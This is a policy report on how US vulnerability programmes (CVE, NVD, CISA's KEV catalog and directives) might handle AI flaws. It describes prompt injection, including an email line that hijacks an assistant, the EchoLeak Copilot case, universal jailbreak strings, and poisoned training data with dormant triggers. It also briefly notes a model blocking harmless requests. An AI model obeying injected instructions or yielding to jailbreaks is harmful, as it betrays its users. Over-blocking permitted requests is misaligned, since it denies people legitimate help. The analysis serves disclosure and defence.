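# AI Vulnerabilities in US Federal Cybersecurity Policy: Existing Programmes or New Ones

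## How the United States handles software flaws, and what counts as an AI vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can use to break its security. Large pieces of software always contain some, and over more than two decades the United States has built national programmes to record software vulnerabilities, rank them and push for them to be fixed. Four organisations do most of this work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and funds much of it. MITRE, a non-profit company that works for the government, runs the central list of vulnerabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, keeps a database that adds detail to that list. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects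 military and classified networks, has a smaller role, mainly helping to write guidance.

These programmes developed around ordinary software, where a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake and the fix is a corrected version. Some flaws in AI systems involve no coding mistake, because the model has learned to behave in a way that an attacker can exploit. It is still an open question in federal policy whether such flaws belong in the existing programmes, in new ones or with the companies that build the systems.

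### One bug, from discovery to deadline

*2026年12月4日の脆弱性* (2026), one day's list from the Japanese tracking site 脆弱性ウォッチ, includes CVE-2026-87887 among its 529 vulnerabilities. The flaw is in the plugins that connect Acronis Backup to cPanel & WHM and to Plesk, control panels that web-hosting companies use. The plugins did not check permissions properly, so sensitive information could leak. This ordinary bug is a convenient example of what happens at each step.

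If an attacker finds a flaw like this first, the rest of the process starts late. A researcher who wants the flaw fixed can publish it immediately, but that alerts attackers as well as users. Telling only the vendor leaves the vendor free to do nothing. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, then publishes once there is a fix or a deadline has passed.

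Vendors usually have 90 days to fix a reported flaw before its details are published. The best-known version of this deadline is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. If the vendor ships a patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install it. A patch on day 47 therefore leads to publication on day 77. Without a patch, the team publishes on day 90, although a vendor can ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only seven days to patch it. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also publish, about a week after each report, the names of the vendor and product and the date the deadline expires. No law requires vendors to meet these deadlines, but they are under pressure to do so because they know the details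 will be published either way.

A researcher who gets no answer from a vendor, or who finds a flaw that affects many vendors, can turn to a coordinator. The main American one is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. On its platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), the finder, the vendors and the coordinator can discuss a case in private. Anyone can send a report through CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE*, with or without an account. CISA sponsors the platform and runs its own disclosure programme on it. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, staff collect and validate a report, analyse it with the vendor, coordinate a fix, give users time to apply it and then publish. If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early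 as 45 days after it first tried to make contact, half of Project Zero's period, whether or not a patch exists.

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, describes what vendors should offer researchers who report flaws. NSA (2026) presented it in July as a model for any supplier. The agencies want each supplier to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that says which systems researchers may test, by what methods, and where to send their findings. They suggest replying within two or three business days. They also recommend a "safe harbor" clause, a written promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not take legal action over it. Researchers have reason to want that promise in writing because of American anti-hacking law. In return, researchers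 should go no further than they need to confirm that the flaw exists.

The agencies criticise companies that make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements and companies that fix flaws silently. Leaving a flaw out of the release notes makes customers far less likely to install the fix. The agencies do not say how many days an embargo should last, but they warn that a long one may not reduce risk, since attackers can find the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants tends to leak.

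American companies do not have to follow any of this advice. CISA can give orders only to federal civilian agencies, and its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires them to publish their own disclosure policies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on suppliers that operate in the EU. The 2026 guide does not mention AI models, although CISA's page on its own programme lists AI among the technologies the programme covers.

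Once the vendor has confirmed the flaw, it needs an identifier. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known software flaw a CVE ID, so that a vendor, the maker of a scanning tool and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same bug. MITRE runs the programme and CISA sponsors it. The IDs come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign them within an agreed scope. CISA counted more than 460 CNAs in September 2025. Large vendors are often the CNAs for their own products, and CISA serves as a CNA of last resort. The 2026 guide recommends that vendors assign IDs to flaws their own staff find as well as those outsiders report, and publish the record promptly once they have confirmed and mitigated the flaw.

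CVE records, in the agencies' words, "serve as a prerequisite for the U.S. government's vulnerability response". Most of the later steps in that response do not happen for a flaw that has no CVE record.

The CVE programme depends on federal money. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put CISA's contract with MITRE at $57.8 million, with an extension in April 2025 that ran to March 2026. According to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, CISA and MITRE have since agreed new terms, which remain opaque even to members of the CVE board.

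A CVE record normally carries a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The score runs from 0 to 10 and is based on fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user must act first, and how badly a successful attack would damage the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. The Acronis bug scores 7.5, which counts as high. The same day's list includes another failure to check permissions, in Microsoft's Azure Center for SAP Solutions, which scores 10.0 and could let an attacker with no login run code over the network. The base score estimates how bad a flaw could be and how easy it would be to use, but does not measure how many attackers are using it.

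Published records then flow into NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), usually within an hour, according to the NVD. Its analysts "enrich" the records by reading the references, labelling the type of weakness with a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (a catalogue that MITRE hosts), adding CVSS scores, and listing the affected products in a machine-readable format. Scanners need that product list to match a record to the machines on a network. The analysts are contractors paid by NIST, and CISA contributed funding until 2024, when it did not renew its support, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

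*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's count of new CVEs had passed 100,000 by mid-November. NIST used to aim to enrich every CVE, but since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to three groups. *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists these as flaws that CISA lists as exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" under Executive Order 14028, which includes operating systems, web browsers, identity systems and backup software. The Acronis bug seems to fall into two of these groups. Other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST adds detail to them only if someone requests it by email and the agency has the capacity. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one (NIST, 2026). CISA runs a parallel enrichment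 service, Vulnrichment, which becomes important at the deadline stage.

The vendor is responsible for writing the patch and pays for it. If a full fix will take a long time, the 2026 guide recommends releasing a mitigation, such as a configuration change. The agencies also suggest that the vendor look for other bugs of the same class and let the researcher check the fix. A patch protects customers only once they install it, and by then attackers can also read the published record.

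CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog for flaws that attackers have used, while other flaws are left to routine maintenance. To be added, a flaw needs a CVE ID, confirmed exploitation, and some guidance on how to fix it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s new KEV nomination form opens reporting to vendors and researchers*. In May 2026 CISA (2026) put up a web form for outsiders to nominate flaws. The agency confirmed that attackers had used the Acronis bug and added it to the catalog, but the Azure flaw with the maximum score of 10.0 was not marked as exploited on the Japanese list.

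CISA created the KEV catalog in 2021 through a binding operational directive, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, replaced the scheme's flat deadlines. How quickly an agency must act now depends on whether the affected machine is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether success would bring partial or total control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE ID, through services such as Vulnrichment, and each agency works out the first for itself. According to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, the deadline is 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next scheduled upgrade for the least risky cases. The deadline for the Acronis bug is 17 December 2026, about two weeks after the Japanese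 listing, which fits the 14-day tier.

CISA (2026) also requires agencies, in designated cases, to check whether an intruder got in before they applied the patch. Agencies do the patching themselves, and CISA seems to have little power to punish those that patch late. Under the 2021 scheme, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

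The directive does not cover national security systems, or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It also does not bind contractors directly, although CISA has told agencies to review their contracts with that in mind, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It affects cloud services indirectly, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that clears them for government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. The directive sets no deadline for a private company with the Acronis plugins on its servers.

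### Three things people call AI vulnerabilities

"AI vulnerability" can mean a coding error in an AI product, a weakness in how a model behaves, or a flaw that an AI system found in unrelated software. The processes described above treat these very differently.

AI products consist largely of ordinary software, such as web servers, login pages and command-line tools, and they have ordinary bugs. One example is CVE-2026-85259, which affects Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for using the Gemini model, and a companion add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub. 脆弱性ウォッチ's *2026年12月2日の脆弱性* (2026) describes it as code injection, an old type of error in which a program runs an outsider's input as commands, and gives its score as 10.0. Versions from before 12 May 2026 are affected. The vulnerability system handled this flaw as it would one in a backup plugin, with a number, a score and a cut-off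 version. However, the case is near the border between ordinary software flaws and AI-specific ones. The attacker's way in was specially written text in a GitHub issue (a public bug report or request), which an automated workflow then processed, and prompt injection also relies on hostile text placed where an AI tool will read it.

An AI-specific vulnerability comes from how a model learns or behaves. In prompt injection, someone places text where an AI system will read it and the system wrongly treats it as an instruction. Suppose that an assistant sorts a company's email, and one incoming message contains a line telling it to forward the finance folder. The model takes in its owner's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and it may obey the wrong one. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, so that a chatbot which normally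 declines to help with weapons gives the help after all. Poisoned training data is material that someone has planted so that the model learns a behaviour its developer never intended, perhaps one that stays dormant until a certain phrase appears. Model theft can mean copying a model's abilities by questioning it at length and training another model on the answers. (If a thief instead takes the model's files from a badly secured server, that is an ordinary break-in.)

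Developers cannot fix any of these weaknesses by correcting a faulty line of code. Some can also affect many developers' systems at once. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 channels for reporting AI problems, calls these flaws "universal" and points out that whoever finds one has to notify each developer separately.

Many failures of AI systems involve no attacker, and Longpre and colleagues' definitions help to classify them. Their widest term is "flaw", which they define as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system, with or without malice. Security professionals use "vulnerability" for conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical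 advice in response to an honest question has a flaw, but it is much harder to call this a vulnerability, since nobody broke into anything. If a patient follows the advice and falls ill, that is an incident.

The federal statute that CISA cites for its disclosure work defines a security vulnerability broadly, as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help to defeat a "security control". An injected instruction that makes an assistant hand over private files clearly fits this definition. A jailbreak fits only if a model's trained refusals count as a security control, and the definition allows either reading.

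In the remaining sense, an AI vulnerability is a software flaw found by an AI system. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, is an AI system that searches software for vulnerabilities. It finds conventional bugs, and Google applied the same disclosure trial to Big Sleep's reports as to those of its human researchers. These bugs need no new category in the CVE list, since a memory error in a video library is the same error whoever finds it. The strain comes from how many flaws AI systems find and how quickly, so the government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for these flaws whose output still goes through VINCE, as Wiley Rein describes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

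The categories can overlap, because one is defined by who found the flaw and the others by where it lies. If Big Sleep had found the Gemini CLI bug, it would have been both an ordinary bug in an AI product and an AI-discovered vulnerability. Much federal activity on AI and vulnerabilities concerns AI-discovered vulnerabilities. CISA justified BOD 26-04 partly on the grounds that AI raises the number of flaws people identify and shortens the time before attackers use them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. This concern is about AI as a tool for attacking software, and it offers little guidance on what to do when the weakness is in the model.

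### The policy question

Three broad answers are available for flaws in AI systems.

The government could extend the existing programmes. CNAs would issue CVE IDs for prompt injections and perhaps for jailbreaks, and the severity scores and weakness codes would be adapted to cover them. CISA would list those that attackers use, and federal agencies would have deadlines for dealing with them.

The United States could build a dedicated programme with its own reporting process, definitions and database. The programme could record flaws that involve no attacker, and incidents along with the flaws that caused them. The CVE list is not meant to record incidents or flaws that involve no attacker.

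Or it could let each developer decide which reports about its own models to accept, what to fix and how much to publish, with the government offering advice at most.

The choice between existing and new programmes need not be the same for every kind of flaw. Ordinary bugs in AI products already go through the CVE system, as the Gemini CLI case did, and few people would want to remove them from it. The choice is harder for AI-specific weaknesses and for the wider class of flaws that may not be security problems.

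## What happens when an AI flaw enters the vulnerability record system

Extending the existing programmes to AI flaws would in practice mean giving those flaws CVE records, because NIST's database, the KEV catalog and the federal deadlines all work from those records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require a CNA to name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the weakness, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public reference. The CNA should also list the versions that contain the fix. Most records include a severity score.

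Some AI flaws fit the record form, while others are recorded with fields left blank. Jailbreaks may never be recorded, because security specialists disagree about whether they are vulnerabilities.

### Two flaws, one form

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Copilot answers questions by reading material such as the user's email and documents, so attackers could plant a prompt injection in that material. The researchers who found the flaw named the attack EchoLeak. According to Field Effect, a cybersecurity company, the attack could extract chat histories, documents and SharePoint files without any action by the user. GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, has the complete record.

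The comparison case is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, the kind of flaw that Longpre and colleagues call universal. They cite a 2023 study in which Andy Zou and colleagues ran an automated search on open-weight models for strings of characters that made the models comply when added to a harmful request. The same strings worked on several companies' commercial chatbots, though far more often on some than on others.

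| Part of the record | Copilot prompt injection | Jailbreak on several companies' models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Several, probably with a separate record for each |
| Affected version | A dash | Exact for open-weight models; for hosted ones, whatever the developer discloses |
| Type of weakness | CWE-74, injection | CWE-1427, the prompt-injection code, at a stretch |
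| Severity on CVSS | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NIST | 0 or 5.3, depending on how the analyst reads the scale |
| Reproduction | Impossible for outsiders since Microsoft's fix | Possible, as a success rate over many attempts |
| Fix | A change on Microsoft's servers, with no version number | Retraining or filters, which lower the success rate |

### Product and version

Customers read the version field to find out whether a flaw affects their copy. A prompt injection flaw (CVE-2024-3303) in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, shows how this should work. It let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives three ranges of affected versions, the earliest running from 16.0 up to 17.6.5, so an administrator on 17.6.4 knows to upgrade.

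Microsoft could not do this for Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's own servers, where customers do not choose a version. It entered a dash instead and added the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which the CVE rules require when every affected product exists only as a hosted service. The machine-readable product name has no end point either, so a scanner that applied the record as written would still report Copilot as vulnerable, although Microsoft applied its fix in May 2025. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, an automated forecast of the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, has a similar problem. On 16 November 2026 it still put the Copilot flaw at about 7 per cent, higher than for roughly 94 per cent of CVEs, according to GCVE.

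Hosting causes these problems more than AI does. A 2026 record for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a software kit for building AI agents, covers a crafted prompt that let an attacker run code without the tool's usual human approval. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* gives an exact cut-off, version 0.8.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also has CVEs with numbered fixes, according to the security company Expel. In these cases the customer installs the software, so the version field works as it would for a backup plugin.

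The CVE Board, which governs the programme, discussed versioning in August 2024. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record the worry that AI services change daily or more often, possibly while attackers are using a flaw in them. The suggestion was to build on the programme's existing practice for cloud services. That may be enough for customers, who do not need to know the version if they cannot choose it.

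Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, the version and the access route to repair a flaw, but that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. A jailbreak report that names only "Claude" or "ChatGPT" is of little use to the developer. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.

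It is hard to decide how many records a universal jailbreak should have. Under the rules, products that are vulnerable because they share code get a single CVE ID, and products that do not share code should get one each. Rival companies' chatbots are separate models, so the 2023 strings would produce a series of records, and each company would have the first chance to accept or refuse its own. A CNA may explain the connection in the description, but the jailbreak would have no single identifier, even though the CVE list is meant to give each flaw one.

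An assistant built on another company's model may be vulnerable because of how it uses that model. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each insecure product gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality. Otherwise, a single ID covers them all. Nobody has settled which case applies to prompt injection. According to the catalogue entry for this weakness, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones, which points towards one ID for the underlying model.

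NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and the software that runs on them, argues instead that CVEs should be assigned to applications and frameworks. It regards a model's susceptibility to hostile input as a statistical property that application designers must allow for. It would also leave tampered models and poisoned training data to supply-chain security tools. The CVE rules, however, let a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, so a backdoored model could qualify.

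### Type of weakness

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The entry began with an outside proposal in March 2023, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE's staff were still revising it in 2026. By then, people from the CWE and CVE communities had set up a joint AI working group to find and fill gaps in their coverage of AI, as CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* explains.

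The GitLab record uses the new code, but the Copilot record does not. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the flaw was first classed as CWE-77, command injection. Microsoft now classes it as CWE-74, a broader category that covers all injection. Anyone who searches the CVE list by the prompt injection code will therefore miss one of the best-known examples. CNAs choose the codes themselves and can pick an older, more familiar one.

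Counts of AI flaws in the CVE list depend on this labelling, which is one reason to treat them as rough. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, avoided the codes by having a group of AI agents read and sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The agents classed about 2,000 records (1.57 per cent) as relevant to AI. Only about 670 of these (0.52 per cent of all records) involved attacks on the AI itself, and the rest concerned the software supply chain around it.

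Two other schemes are widely used, though neither assigns identifiers to individual flaws. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, from a software security non-profit, ranks the main risks. Prompt injection came first in both the 2023 and 2025 editions, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but a CNA can accept prompt injection flaws and refuse jailbreaks, so a flaw's OWASP category does not determine whether a CNA will accept it.

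### Severity

Microsoft and NIST scored the Copilot flaw with the same version of CVSS and got different results. Both judged that an attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft also judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could alter some data, but NIST disagreed on both points. Under the CVSS formula, counting the wider damage raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and counting the altered data as well raises it to 9.3.

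Because Copilot has permission to open the user's files, an analyst can reasonably see a leaked document as damage to Copilot or as damage to the separate system that stores it. The same is true of any assistant that acts with its user's permissions. Such disagreements will be visible less often now that NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that the vendor has already scored.

CVSS also handles jailbreaks badly, because it measures only harm to the system under attack. If someone talks a chatbot into giving instructions for an attack on a third party, the chatbot's own data stays secret and its service keeps running. If an analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as "none", the formula returns 0, however easy the jailbreak is. An analyst who counted the failed refusal as a slight loss of integrity would give 5.3 to a jailbreak that anyone could carry out over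 the internet. Neither score reflects how dangerous the instructions are.

Anthropic has proposed a scale made for the purpose. It followed an episode in 2026 in which a jailbreak led to export controls on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and the controls were later lifted. Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and began work on a shared rubric with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, as IT Brief New Zealand reported. It has four measures:

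- how much capability the jailbreak unlocks
- how wide a range of tasks it unlocks
- how easily someone could turn it into a weapon
- how easily others could discover it

These measures suit jailbreaks better than the CVSS ones because they concern what an attacker gains. Anthropic presented the scale as a draft and asked for criticism. The scale is meant partly to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. It covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that produced advice on biological weapons would need another scale. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has a commercial reason to score them low. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity, which would reduce that conflict of interest.

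### Reproducing the flaw

A CNA needs only "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. For an ordinary bug, this usually means steps that produce the same effect each time. A language model's output varies between attempts, so the same jailbreak can work once and then fail.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes a basic difference between software and machine learning. People expect a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad output proves little, and an issue has to meet a standard of statistical validity. In the paper's example of a spam filter, a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for an update to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get messages past the filter.

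The number of attempts therefore matters. If a jailbreak works 2 per cent of the time, a tester who tries it 50 times has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no success. The tester would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2 per cent. A low rate may still be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts. The most useful entry in a record would be a success rate, with the model, the settings and the number of tries, but the CVE rules do not require one.

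Hosted services add a further obstacle because, as Cattell and Ghosh also noted, nobody outside the vendor can reproduce a flaw once the vendor has repaired it. Anyone can install GitLab 17.6.4 and 17.6.5 and compare them, but nobody outside Microsoft can do the same with the Copilot of April 2025, so later readers have to rely on the researchers' account and Microsoft's confirmation. Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone who kept a copy of a 2023 model can still test the 2023 strings on it.

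The CVE Program has recently set a higher standard of evidence for AI companies that want to assign IDs to bugs their models find in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, human validation and the clearest available information on affected versions. Participants must identify each product by a repository or download. The pilot is about AI-discovered vulnerabilities, but it shows what the programme regards as a good record, and a hosted assistant has no repository or download to identify it by.

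### The fix, and who can check it

Microsoft reserved the Copilot ID on 9 April 2025, changed its servers in May and published the record on 11 June. Field Effect reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Customers had nothing to install, so the fix reached all of them and was quicker and more complete than most patching. However, customers cannot tell whether Microsoft blocked the whole method or only the wording that the researchers had used.

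Software that customers install is easier to check because a scanner can compare version numbers, but scanners don't cover every flaw. Expel found that the scanning technology it looked at covered only 44 per cent of the Claude CVEs on its list.

Under the CVE rules, a CNA should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, and it may treat whatever an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability. A jailbreak with no known cure could therefore have a record. Counting jailbreaks is harder. CNAs treat flaws as separate vulnerabilities if each could be fixed independently. Developers respond to jailbreaks by retraining the model or by adding classifiers, which are filters that inspect requests and answers. One round of retraining may make a hundred known jailbreaks less reliable without eliminating any of them, and it is unclear whether these are a hundred vulnerabilities or one.

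CNAS believes that developers can harden their defences enough to minimise successful attacks, but that the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests will remain exploitable. Stronger filters can also block harmless requests. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Fable 5 blocks some when its classifiers give uncertain results, because it has a wider safety margin than earlier models. Calling a jailbreak "fixed" therefore means judging what success rate and how many false alarms are acceptable, but the CVE format offers only the statuses "affected", "unaffected" and "unknown".

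### The CVE Program's position on AI

Under the only programme rule that names AI, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an ID solely by the type of technology, such as cloud or artificial intelligence. AI products are therefore neither exempt nor in a separate category, and each case depends on the general definition of a vulnerability. That definition covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy".

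EchoLeak clearly meets this definition, because private files could leave the company. Whether a jailbreak meets it depends on whether a developer's rules about content amount to a security policy. Under another rule, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. The programme reworded this rule in August 2026 without mentioning jailbreaks. The rule counts against them, because a model's trained refusals and the classifiers around it look a good deal like inherently imperfect detection. Someone seeking an ID for a universal jailbreak could reply that a defence is fundamentally ineffective if one string defeats it across several companies.

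In an older case of the same kind, the research firm Skylight Cyber found a way past a malware detector from the company Cylance, which used machine learning to decide whether a file was dangerous. CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note warning the public about this flaw in the model's judgement, but the flaw never received a CVE ID, as Cattell and Ghosh recount.

The programme has spent more than two years trying to settle these questions. By August 2024 an informal AI group had published one blog post and was collecting cases that CNAs found difficult. The group regarded ordinary vulnerabilities in AI tools as straightforward, but was less sure about poor output, or about a model trained on medical data that performs badly when a company uses it for business. In January 2025 it was drafting a position statement for the Board, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).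 Later that month, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed" results from the group's survey of its members on which cases deserved a CVE ID. If the group's specialists could not agree, hundreds of CNAs working separately are unlikely to be consistent.

By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which opening a malicious model file runs an attacker's code. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) report the group's view that most problems arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The group's view explains why prompt injections in named products get IDs fairly easily, and it leaves little room for assigning one to a jailbreak of the model alone. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security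 company Palo Alto Networks calls for standards for AI vulnerabilities to be built into the CVE Program. It points out that most security tools assume predictable, rule-based behaviour and can miss attacks on a model for long periods.

The programme's attention has since moved to bugs that AI systems find. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its online forum on AI in July 2026, where the talks and panels were about report volume, false positives and overworked maintainers. The notes from the CVE Program (2026) give a few lines to risks such as prompt attacks and data leakage, in a summary of survey answers. CISA has also asked AI companies to take a larger part in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The agency seems mainly interested in what their models can discover.

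Without detailed guidance, AI companies that have become CNAs make many of the decisions themselves. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) from its CVE policy and directs people who find them to separate safety channels. It also generally does not assign IDs to flaws on its own servers, so EchoLeak would probably have no CVE record if it had been a flaw in one of OpenAI's hosted products. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 and that its scope expressly includes services.

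OpenAI's approach to server-side flaws seems to conflict with the rule against basing ID decisions on the type of technology. CNAs should also assign an ID when a flaw requires action or a risk assessment by someone else. OpenAI can argue that its customers have nothing to install, but a business whose confidential files were open to theft for months has a risk to assess even if the flaw has been fixed.

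A company's refusal to issue an ID does not have to be final. If a flaw is already public and the CNA with the best claim to it declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that a vulnerability exists, it must direct another CNA to issue the ID. A CNA that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning an ID. The CVE Program must also consider changing its rules if people come to agree about a "vulnerability-like" issue. A researcher with a published jailbreak could use the Root's review to force a ruling, and the programme could bring jailbreaks in without any new law.

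### The case for a separate process

Cattell and Ghosh concluded in 2024 that the existing system could not be extended enough to cover AI flaws. They proposed a parallel process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, to handle biased results and other harmful failures as well as security problems. Its main addition is adjudication, in which someone other than the reporter and the vendor would decide whether a reported flaw is real. Developers would describe a model's scope and intended purpose in a document called a model card, and adjudicators would judge reported flaws against that description.

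They argue for adjudication because both sides can be wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. Facebook's systems for removing hate speech and spam apply a long, complicated rulebook to billions of people. A critic can assemble damning examples that reflect nothing worse than the known error rate, and Facebook can reject a valid complaint on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. The CVE system has a procedure for disputed records but no agreed way to decide whether an error rate is acceptable.

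Cattell and Ghosh also raised practical objections, several of which have since weakened. They could point to only two CVEs that MITRE recognised as concerning machine learning, but Maugeri has now counted hundreds. They reported that the field had no agreed list of weaknesses, but CWE-1427 now covers the most common one. They described IDs for hosted services as rare. Microsoft, a large vendor, has issued one for Copilot, although OpenAI's policy shows that others may not.

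Ghosh has since helped to lead the FLARE-AI project with Longpre. Instead of creating a wholly separate process, FLARE-AI lets a person write one report in a standard format and send it to several developers and coordinators at once, including existing security bodies. Two of its authors work at CERT, and security professionals the team consulted stressed that it should stay compatible with CVE and CWE. A single report would cover a universal jailbreak, which the CVE rules would split into several records, and each developer could still assign an ID if it chose to.

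The argument for a separate process remains strong for flaws that involve no attacker, because under the CVE rules CNAs should not count behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability. It is weaker for prompt injection, which CNAs already record, though untidily. Jailbreaks are the difficult case because they involve an attacker and a defence but often do no damage to the system itself.

### AI products on the list of exploited flaws

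CISA has added ordinary software bugs in AI products to the KEV catalog after attackers exploited them. In May 2025 it added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in, and did not involve the AI model behind the application. CISA could treat it like any other software bug because it was a missing login check with a fix in a numbered release.

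The catalog requires a CVE ID and confirmed exploitation. EchoLeak had an ID, but CISA's analysts recorded in June 2025 that they knew of no attacks, though they judged that an attacker could automate the method and that its technical impact was "total". CISA could not add a universal jailbreak to the catalog until a CNA had given it an ID, however many people used it.

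## How AI companies receive flaw reports, and the legal risk of sending one

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it to the company that built the system, which can fix it even if the flaw never receives a CVE ID. If the government leaves AI flaws to the companies, finders will have to rely on this route. It works only if the company has an address for reports, accepts reports of that kind of flaw, and does not ban or sue people who test its products.

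Companies that want outside reports usually publish a disclosure policy. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays researchers for valid reports.

### What 264 companies accept

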